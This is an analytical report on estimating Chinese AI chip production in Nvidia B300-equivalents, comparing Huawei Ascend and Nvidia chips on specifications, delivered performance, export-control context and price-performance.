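# Estimating China's AI chip output in Blackwell-equivalents from spending and price-performance

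## What is being estimated and why the figures are uncertain

China's AI chip output is the total computing power of the AI chips that Chinese chip designers produce in a year. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert the total into units of one familiar model. One B300-equivalent is the computing power of a single B300, the top chip in the Blackwell generation from the American company Nvidia. Many published estimates instead use the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022.

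In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, the largest Chinese AI chip designer, to produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about one-seventh as fast. Multiplying the two gives Huawei roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's computing power. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips, because Huawei publishes their speed but not how many it makes.

Estimates of China's AI chip output matter to the debate over which chips the United States should let China buy. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, October 2025) estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling. If Washington approved the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed to sell in China, the advantage would shrink to less than four times.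 Without imports, the computing power China obtains depends mainly on what Chinese designers can produce, so an error in estimating domestic output directly changes the ratio.

Output in one year differs from the installed stock, which is all the chips in service, whatever year they were made. It also differs from the computing power available inside China, which also includes imported, smuggled and rented foreign chips. Some Chinese output serves customers elsewhere. For example, Huawei's cloud division began selling access to clusters of its newest chips outside China on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

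### Inside an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a package of several pieces of silicon made in different factories. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it, holding data and sending it to the logic die. Memory makers produce HBM by stacking thin memory dies. The logic die and HBM both rest on an interposer, usually another slice of silicon, whose dense wiring connects them.

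A single logic die is limited to about 850 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Designers who need more area put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has one die of 814 square millimeters. Blackwell joins two dies with a total area of more than 1,600 square millimeters and has room for eight stacks of HBM, according to a presentation for Nvidia by Tirumala and Wong (2024).

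Yield, the share of a factory's dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimeters but would yield only 12% on a die of 800 square millimeters. This is probably why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters in its 2025 chip to two of about 400 in its 2026 chip. Someone who knows exactly how many silicon wafers a factory processes can therefore still be far off on the number of finished chips.

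Memory affects which tasks a chip is good for. A language model first reads the user's prompt, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer, a stage called decode, in which the chip must repeatedly read the model from memory, so memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver per second) often limits its speed. Huawei packages the same 2026 logic die in two ways. The Ascend 950PR has cheaper memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second and is meant for decode and training. An estimate that counts only arithmetic treats the two chips as equal. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's chairmen, described both memories as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR, a slower and more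 plentiful kind.

### Operations per second and number formats

Chip makers state speed in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second. The figure depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number: sixteen in FP16, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. The H100, for example, reaches about 1 PFLOPS in FP16 and 2 in FP8. Nvidia's version of FP4 limits the loss of precision by giving each block of 16 values a shared scaling factor, and the company says the resulting accuracy is often within about 1% of FP8.

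US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which partly evens this out. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so the H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 in either format.

Older Ascend chips have no FP8 or FP4 mode, so an analyst comparing them with a Blackwell chip has to pick a format that both can run. The choice greatly affects how many Chinese chips equal one Blackwell.

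Published figures differ even for one chip in one format. Tirumala and Wong listed Blackwell at 20 PFLOPS in FP4. That is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip some multiplications because they involve zeros. The "dense" figure, without that shortcut, is 10 in NVIDIA's later comparison of its chip generations and works out to 9 per chip in NVIDIA's specifications for an eight-chip B200 board. The B300 is listed at 15 PFLOPS in the comparison and 13.5 in the specifications, and Epoch AI uses the lower figure. All of these are peak speeds, and real workloads run slower by an amount that depends heavily on software.

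### The companies and their chips

Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the logic dies, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the HBM. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line, SMIC is the main foundry for its logic dies, and CXMT is the main domestic source of memory. A smaller Chinese firm, XMC, is also starting to make HBM. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

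Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing production at about 80%, so a figure for Huawei alone leaves out about a fifth of the national total. Cambricon planned to make half a million AI chips in 2026, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* (2025). Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design their own AI chips.

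The table lists the chips that matter most for the comparison. The figures for Nvidia's chips come from the company, except Rubin's memory figures, which come from Glenn K. Lockwood's technical notes. The other per-chip values for Rubin follow from Nvidia's totals for a data center with 40,000 Rubin chips. The Ascend figures come from Xu, Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

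| Chip | Designer | Logic dies | Memory and bandwidth | Dense FP8, PFLOPS | Dense FP4, PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 2 | none |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1 | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | 2 | none |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2 | 192 GB, 8 TB/s | about 5 | 9–10 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2 | 288 GB, 8 TB/s | about 5 | 13.5–15 |
| Rubin | Nvidia | 2 | 288 GB, 22 TB/s | 17.5 | 35 (training), 50 (inference) |
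| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 1 | 64 GB | none | none |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2 | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | none | none |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 2 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 1 | 2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 2 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | 1 | 2 |

The Chinese and foreign supply chains overlap. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025. Whether such a chip counts as Chinese output depends on the definition. Epoch AI counts it, and of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects Huawei to produce in 2026, only about 240,000 contain Chinese-made HBM.

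### The export controls

US sanctions in 2019 strained Huawei's supply chain almost immediately. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed broader controls, restricting sales to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia got around the second threshold by blowing tiny fuses on its A100 chips to slow their links, then selling them in China as A800s. It did something similar with the H100. BIS closed that loophole a year later.

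Other controls limit what China can make itself. Restrictions on lithography machines, which print the circuits, keep SMIC on older, less dense processes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that Chinese firms are barred from having their AI chips made in overseas factories. Since the start of 2025, they have also been unable to legally buy advanced HBM as a separate component. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around some of these controls by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the memory controls took effect.

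The latest rule came into force on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting, in third countries, the chips they cannot import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule requires a license when a data center gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is roughly 200 to 300 B300s, depending on the number format. The rule also makes it harder for foundries outside China to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as something other than a data center chip, which narrows the route that Huawei used in 2024. Congress may go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) mentions a proposal to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match US limits on exports to Chinese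 chipmakers.

### Why Huawei and SMIC do not publish the numbers

Huawei and SMIC have good reason not to disclose these figures. A breakdown of Ascend production by source would show US officials how many foreign dies and memory stacks had reached Huawei despite export controls, and SMIC's yields would show them which equipment controls were working. CSIS makes a similar point about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which would be admitting a breach of US law if it said it had trained its models on H100s.

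For years Huawei said little in public about Ascend. TMTPost's *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair* (2025) describes the September 2025 keynote as the line's public return, more than 2,000 days after the first Ascend chips. In that speech Xu gave speeds, memory sizes and release quarters for chips up to 2028, but he did not give production volumes or yields, or name the manufacturer. The only quantity he gave was that Huawei had installed more than 300 systems of up to 384 Ascend 910Cs each. If all 300 were full, they would hold about 115,000 chips, a small part of the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2025.

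Most other public volume figures come from leaks. IEEE ComSoc relays a press report in which unnamed people described Huawei's production targets for 2025 and 2026. Those targets included dies that Huawei already had in inventory and relied on internal yield estimates, so they do not show how many chips were finished or how many SMIC can make in a year.

Official statements can also be optimistic. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies toward 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company conceded at its September 2026 conference that its supply cannot keep up. That admission is more believable because it doesn't benefit Huawei, but it includes no figures.

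### From money or from factories

Without production figures, analysts can estimate output in two ways. The first is to divide annual spending on Chinese AI chips by their average price to get a number of chips, then convert that number into B300-equivalents using each chip's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives the sort of figure this method starts from. Revenue figures are easier to find than production data, but prices are uncertain. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and used $20,000 as a reasonable guess, compared with roughly $40,000 for a B300. Demand has also reportedly pushed up the price of the 950PR by about 20%, and an increase like that raises spending without adding computing power.

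The other method starts from factory capacity. Wafers per month, dies per wafer and yield give the number of working logic dies, and the supply of memory and packaging limits how many of those can become finished chips. Estimates depend on which component the analyst follows. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* uses logic capacity and concludes that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all of its advanced capacity, which would be ten million chips or more at two dies per chip. Epoch AI used memory supply, which it considers the tighter limit, and estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026.

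Analysts can check one method against the other. Revenue of $12 billion and production of 1.5 million chips would imply an average price of $8,000, less than half of Epoch AI's guess for the 950DT. Some of this gap is expected because half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which have cheaper memory, and more than a quarter are older 910Cs. Revenue from chips made late in the year may also arrive the following year. The gap is still wide, and the public figures are not enough to tell whether the price, the revenue or the chip count is wrong.

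## How many Chinese chips equal one Blackwell

Whichever method an analyst uses to count Chinese chips, the count still has to become an amount of computing power. The performance ratio, k, makes that conversion. It is the number of Chinese chips that equal one B300 on a stated measure, so dividing a chip count by k gives B300-equivalents:

B300-equivalents = number of Chinese chips ÷ k

If k is the number of Chinese chips that match one B300, a million chips would be 200,000 B300-equivalents at a k of 5 and 125,000 at a k of 8. For Huawei's recent chips, k ranges from about 2 to about 10. No single value suits every purpose, because the B300's lead is much larger in arithmetic than in memory, and because software uses some chips more efficiently than others.

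### Comparing specifications

In FP4, the Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS and the B300 reaches 13.5, so k is 6.75, or 7.5 with Nvidia's higher figure of 15. In FP8, the 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) uses both 4.5 and 5 PFLOPS for the B300, so k is 4.5 to 5. The FP4 ratio is higher because the B300 triples its speed when going from FP8 to FP4, while chips typically double theirs, as the 950 does. A B200 is about as fast as a B300 in FP8 and a third slower in FP4.

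The gap is smaller when the chips are compared on memory. The B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second and the 950DT's delivers 4, so k is 2. The 950PR's delivers 1.6, so k is 5. The B300 has twice the memory capacity of the full 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 are a 96 GB version, and it would take three of those to match a B300's capacity.

A wrong number in a reputable source can easily double k. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an essay in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, lists the B200 at roughly 10 PFLOPS of dense FP8. That is about twice the Institute for Progress's figure and matches the chip's FP4 speed instead. Dividing it by the 950's 1 PFLOPS would give ten Chinese chips per Blackwell.

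Some of the chips Huawei ships also fall short of its own specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports that the Atlas 350, a card with one 950PR, delivers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Those figures raise k to about 8.7 in FP4 and 5.7 in bandwidth. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei therefore sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic, while Nvidia sorts only the logic. Huawei does not publish how many chips fall into each grade, so a k calculated from the headline specifications is probably somewhat too low for the average chip.

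### The older 910C

The 910C runs neither FP8 nor FP4, so the comparison has to use FP16. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news article citing Institute for Progress figures, gives the 910C a TPP (the measure in US export rules) of 12,032. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 0.75 PFLOPS in FP16. If the B300 runs FP16 at half its FP8 speed, it reaches 2.25 to 2.5 PFLOPS, so k is 3 to 3.3. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, also put the 910C at one-third of a Blackwell.

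This makes the 2025 chip, the 910C, look stronger than its 2026 successor, the 950. The 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, a third less than the 910C, mainly because Huawei cut the area of the logic dies by about 40% while performance per square millimeter rose only slightly.

Which chip is faster depends on how the user handles the number format. If a company wants to run a model that stores its numbers in FP8, the 950 can do this directly at 1 PFLOPS. On a 910C, the company could either calculate in FP16, at a slower 0.75 PFLOPS, or convert the model to INT8, a format that stores whole numbers in eight bits. The 910C's TPP of 12,032 corresponds to about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, about 50% more than the 950's rate in FP8. DeepSeek has run its models on 910Cs this way, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The 950DT still has faster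 memory than the 910C, and Cunningham estimates that it uses about a third as much energy for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model generates.

### Why TPP and FP8 disagree

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits can give different results in different formats, and US regulators take the highest as its TPP. For the B300 the results are:

- FP4: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000
- FP8: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000

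The B300's TPP is therefore 60,000, whether or not its owner uses FP4. That makes k 7.5 for the 950 and 5 for the 910C. Adamson and colleagues used the ratio of 5 to convert 275,000 910Cs into 55,000 B300-equivalents.

The formula assumes that two FP4 operations are worth exactly one FP8 operation. The Institute for Progress, which had also published the report by Adamson and colleagues, objected in December 2025 that this is untrue for many AI workloads. A chip's extra speed in FP4 doesn't help if the model loses too much accuracy in that format. The institute therefore used FP8 as its main measure and also gave FP4 results.

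For training, it argued that FP8 was the leading format and that no flagship model was known to have used FP4. OpenAI's GPT-OSS mixed FP4 with more precise formats, so training it could not use the chip's FP4 circuits. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that do not support 4-bit training.

The argument about inference (running a finished model) was based on memory. An older Nvidia chip can store a model's weights (its learned numbers) in FP4 and do the calculations in FP8, which halves the data it reads for each weight. Reading that data is usually the bottleneck when a model generates its answer, so the older chip gets most of FP4's benefit without FP4 circuits. Those circuits could help more with prefill (processing the prompt), which depends more on arithmetic.

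This case for FP8 is weaker a year later, at least for inference. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in 2026 with much of it in FP4. By June, engineers could run those parts with four-bit weights and calculations on Nvidia's newest Blackwell systems, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). The institute was also comparing Blackwell with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which lack FP4. The Ascend 950 supports FP4, so it and the B300 can at least be compared in the same format. FP8 remains the safer measure for training and for any total that includes 910Cs.

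### Converting H100-equivalents

The same disagreement affects conversions of published totals from H100-equivalents to B300-equivalents. Adamson and colleagues treat 13.9 million H100-equivalents as 3.67 million B300-equivalents, or about 3.8 H100s per B300, which is the ratio of the two chips' TPPs. In FP8, the H100 reaches 1.98 PFLOPS and the B300 reaches 4.5 to 5, so a B300 is worth only about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s.

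Take Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Its main text describes the conversion as based on TPP, while a note gives the calculation in FP8, with FP16 for the 910C. For the Chinese chips the choice makes no difference. A 950 is about half an H100 on either basis, and a 910C is about three-quarters. But it matters a great deal for the B300:

| H100s per B300 | Basis | 880,000 H100-equivalents become |
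|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | TPP, with 15 PFLOPS in FP4 | about 230,000 B300-equivalents |
| 3.4 | TPP, with 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 | about 260,000 |
| 2.5 | FP8, with 5 PFLOPS | about 350,000 |
| 2.3 | FP8, with 4.5 PFLOPS | about 390,000 |

For the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, these totals imply an average k of about 6.5 at the top of the table and 3.9 at the bottom. Any of the four rates is defensible if the analyst uses it for both countries. But dividing China's total by 2.3 and comparing the result with a US total that another analyst divided by 3.8 would overstate China's share by about two-thirds.

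Epoch AI's statement that Huawei's chips deliver roughly one-seventh the computing power of Nvidia's is easy to misuse in the same way. It compares the average chip each company produces in 2026, and Nvidia's average includes the much faster Rubin. The figure is close to the FP4 ratio of 6.75 only by coincidence.

### Liang Wenfeng's four to one

All of these ratios use peak speeds. The best-known claim about delivered performance comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 question-and-answer session with investors, he said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Bloomberg reported soon afterward that DeepSeek had paused a fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated about the leak, which suggests the transcript is genuine.

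Cunningham tested the claim for the newsletter Tech Buzz China. He found that, on specifications alone, about three 910Cs or 4.5 to 5.1 chips from the 950 series equal one Blackwell, so four to one is plausible for a mixture. He then modeled how many tokens a day the 16,000 chips could process if they all ran DeepSeek V4 Pro. In theory they could process 6.9 trillion, but he considered 3.1 to 4.8 trillion more realistic after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. The realistic range is about 190 to 300 million tokens a day per chip.

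For Nvidia, Cunningham used a measured result: a rack of 72 GB300s, which are B300s paired with Nvidia's general-purpose processors, handled about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Dividing that per-chip figure by the estimated Ascend throughput gives 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends per B300. The Nvidia test had shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips, and Cunningham concluded that the ratio is roughly 3 to 5. A separate model of complete systems gave 2.9 to 3.3 for the 950DT. Both calculations depend on a model of how the Ascends would perform, so they are weaker evidence than a side-by-side test.

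Huawei's chips compare much less favorably in training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training performance of either a 910C or a 950DT. For the 950DT, a factor of about five comes from the GB300's higher peak speed, and the remaining factor of about two comes from Nvidia's systems spending more of their time on useful work.

His model of training on Ascends has two main assumptions:

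- **Utilization of 30%.** This is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. The figure comes from Huawei's own report of a well-tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascends.
- **Productive time of 40% to 75%.** For the rest of the time the cluster is recovering from failures, restarting or waiting for communication.

Under his hardware assumptions, 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish in about five. Uncertainty about the 950DTs' efficiency alone gives a range of 33 to 146 days. The 30% efficiency Huawei reported may also be hard to maintain on a cluster eight times as large.

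DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Its specifications imply 76%. Combining the 60% figure with the FP8 exchange rate gives a k of about 4, close to Liang's figure.

DeepSeek has since published numbers from its live service. Each 950DT running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read about 26,000 new prompt tokens per second at full load, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figure is 36 times higher, about 930,000, if it includes text the system had already processed and stored, which made up 97% of the input. Calculating k from either number would require a figure for Nvidia chips serving the same traffic.

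### How much software changes the ratio

Software can change delivered performance more than a new generation of chips does. Epoch AI cites a test in which GB300s produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Shan and colleagues, who tracked DeepSeek V4 Pro for six weeks after its release in April 2026, found that better software raised the output of Nvidia's B200 by about 1.7 times for the same power. On a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, it raised output more than a hundredfold in under a month, though performance was barely usable at first. A delivered k measured in one month can therefore be badly out of date by the next.

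Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, years behind. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Shan and Patel, writing in October 2026, call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN properly supported DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release. A year earlier, only CUDA had done this for DeepSeek's previous models.

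The newer evidence mostly covers inference on models whose developer worked closely with Huawei, and there software probably no longer adds much to k. There is less evidence on training, and Cunningham notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

### Do many weak chips add up?

Dividing by k assumes that five chips, each a fifth as fast as a B300, can do a B300's work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended a version of this assumption on a podcast, arguing that China could simply connect four or ten times as many chips, since AI calculations run in parallel and China has plenty of energy.

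ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most advanced, tightly connected in a few data centers. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips. Nearly 6.5 million of them are older or inference-oriented, and only 50,000 are advanced, spread across several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of leading models, because weaker chips lack the newest number formats, have slower memory, and must exchange more data over a network, which is slower than memory. For example, eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 with one another.

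The argument about memory does not apply well to Huawei's current chips. Matching a B300 in FP8 takes at least 4.5 Huawei 950DTs, which together have 18 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than twice the B300's 8. Three 910Cs also have slightly more bandwidth than one B300. Only the 950PR falls slightly short. The number-format argument is also weaker now that the 950 supports FP4.

The argument about networks is stronger. In training, thousands of chips must repeatedly combine their results before any can continue, so one slow connection can delay them all. Combining results is harder when the work is split among five times as many chips.

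Huawei compensates by building much larger systems. A reader who replied to ChinaTalk pointed to the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 910Cs and reaches about 300 PFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit format. Patel and colleagues calculated that this is almost double the speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, with 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It also uses 4.1 times the power, though they do not consider power a limiting factor in China. The reader also cited the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has 8,192 950DTs and reaches 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8, equal to the arithmetic throughput of roughly 1,600 to 1,800 B300s.

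These systems do not lower k when it is calculated from chip specifications. The CloudMatrix is faster than Nvidia's system because it has more than five times as many chips, but each chip still has only about a third of a Blackwell's performance. Adamson and colleagues call the comparison misleading because Nvidia's customers can also connect many servers into a larger cluster. An estimate of national output already counts every chip, so a large system only helps if it lets the chips spend more time on useful work.

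It is unclear how much the SuperPoD's network helps. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second to any other, even when all of them are sending at once. The CloudMatrix can do the same for 384 chips at 0.4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this for the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips. The SuperPoD instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods together, so data traveling between distant chips may have to pass through congested links. Its advertised bandwidth is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and Huawei has not published how fast data can cross the network. The design could work well for models that divide their work among many small "expert" sections, because a developer can spread the experts across more chips and keep most of the traffic local.

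The best evidence that many weak chips can do the work of fewer strong ones is LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips without having to go back to an earlier saved version. The chips had less memory than an 80 GB Nvidia H800, so Cunningham thinks they were probably 910Bs or similar chips, which are weaker than any discussed above. He finds the account technically feasible, and it counts against the strongest form of ChinaTalk's argument. But Meituan has not disclosed the length of the run or its utilization, so LongCat does not show how many B300s could have done the same job.

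### Values of k

The delivered ratios are the most informative, but applying them to a national total requires guessing how China divides its chips between training and inference. If a million 950DTs were split evenly between inference at a k of 4 and training at a k of 9, they would equal about 180,000 B300s, for an overall k of about 5.5. If Chinese companies keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Ascends mostly for inference, the overall k would be closer to 4.

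The table's arithmetic, TPP and memory rows compare peak specifications, except for the 950's FP16 values, which come from Cunningham. The last two rows are his estimates of delivered performance.

| Measure or workload | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 6.75–7.5 | 6.75–7.5 | no FP4 mode |
| FP8 arithmetic | 4.5–5 | 4.5–5 | no FP8 mode |
| FP16 arithmetic | 4.5–5.1 | 4.5–5.1 | 3–3.3 |
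| TPP | 6.75–7.5 | 6.75–7.5 | 4.5–5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Memory capacity | 2.25 | 2 (3 for the 96 GB version) | 2.25 |
| Inference, delivered | no estimate | about 3–5 | no separate estimate |
| Training, delivered | no estimate | about 8–10 | about 8–10 |

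## What a dollar buys in Chinese and Nvidia chips

A Chinese chip with a fifth of a B300's speed could still be good value if it cost a tenth as much. Price-performance captures this by dividing a chip's computing power by its purchase price. The price-performance disadvantage, r, is how many times more computing power a dollar buys in B300s than in Chinese chips. It follows from the performance ratio and the two prices:

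r = k × (price of the Chinese chip ÷ price of a B300)

If r is 1, a dollar buys the same computing power from either supplier, and if r is higher, the B300 is better value. Like k, r depends on the measure used, but it also changes when either price changes.

### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI compared the B300 with the Ascend 950DT in 2026. A TFLOPS, used in the table, is a thousandth of a PFLOPS.

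| | B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about $40,000 | $20,000 (assumed) |
| FP4 speed | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 speed per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

This makes r about 3.4 in FP4 and exactly 1 in memory bandwidth. Both results depend on the guess that a 950DT costs half as much as a B300. If the 950DT cost $30,000 instead, r would be 5.1 in FP4 and 1.5 in bandwidth.

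If we keep the same prices but use Cunningham's estimates of delivered performance instead of the specifications, r is 4 to 5 for training and 1.5 to 2.5 for inference.

### The price of a B300

Adamson and colleagues used a reported price of about $53,000 for a single B300. With that price and Epoch AI's other figures, r in FP4 falls from 3.4 to about 2.5.

At $20,000 each, a billion dollars buys 50,000 950DTs, which equal about 7,400 B300s in FP4 whatever Nvidia charges. The higher Nvidia price lowers r only because an American buyer gets fewer B300s for the same billion, about 18,900 instead of 25,000.

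Converting Chinese spending with r therefore requires the same B300 price that was used to calculate r. Dividing a billion dollars by a different price, $53,000, and then by 3.4 gives about 5,600 B300-equivalents, which is a quarter too few.

It is hard to say which price is better. Nvidia sells most of these chips in servers and racks. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) had to approximate the price of one B300 from the price of a multi-chip board. Adamson and colleagues also calculated an average of $45,796 for all Blackwell chips. The $53,000 figure is for a single card, and companies that order tens of thousands of cards probably pay less for each.

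### What Ascends cost

None of the available Ascend prices is an official list price. The most recent come from Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. In September, Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The July quotes were therefore probably around $25,000 to $31,000, which is still well above Epoch AI's guess.

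In March, before the 950PR entered mass production, RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, gave a price range of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan. TimesLIVE's *ByteDance, Alibaba show keen interest in Huawei’s new AI chip, sources say* (2026) put the version with ordinary DDR memory at the bottom of that range. The Information attributed the 20% price increase that followed to bulk orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

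The table converts all yuan prices at the September exchange rate of about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Chip | When | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | $20,000 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Ascend 950DT | September 2026 | over 250,000 yuan ($37,300) | quotes to customers, before the chip's release |
| Ascend 950PR | March 2026 | 50,000–70,000 yuan ($7,500–10,400) | reported price before mass production |
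| Ascend 950PR | September 2026 | over 80,000 yuan ($11,900) | reported market price |
| Ascend 910C | start of 2026 | about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) | reported market price |
| Ascend 910C | September 2026 | over 110,000 yuan ($16,400) | reported market price |

Memory costs explain much of the increase. According to Reuters, Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices too.

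At the September prices, r varies widely between chips. The next table uses Epoch AI's figure of $40,000 for the B300. At $53,000, every value of r would be about a quarter lower.

| Chip | r in FP4 | r in FP8 (FP16 for the 910C) | r in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 6.3–7.0 | 4.2–4.7 | 1.9 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2.0–2.2 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ascend 910C | no FP4 mode | 1.2–1.4 | 1.0 |

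The 950DT costs about $25,000 more than the 950PR but has the same logic die, so it does no more arithmetic. Most of the extra money presumably goes on memory. The 950DT provides less than the 950PR even in memory bandwidth per dollar, though a customer who needs fast memory on every chip may have no better Chinese option.

These values could be too high for late 2026. The HBM shortage is worldwide, so the B300's price may also have risen since Epoch AI's estimate. The 950DT figure is the least certain of the three because it comes from price quotes that vary with contract terms, and the chip isn't due until the fourth quarter.

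### Earlier comparisons

Before the 950 series, Nvidia chips were usually compared with the 910C. Adamson and colleagues found that the proposed B30A would deliver 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as a 910C, measured in TPP. They expected a B30A to have half the speed of a B300 and cost $22,500, less than half the B300's price of $53,000. The B300 therefore had a smaller advantage over the 910C, with about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar.

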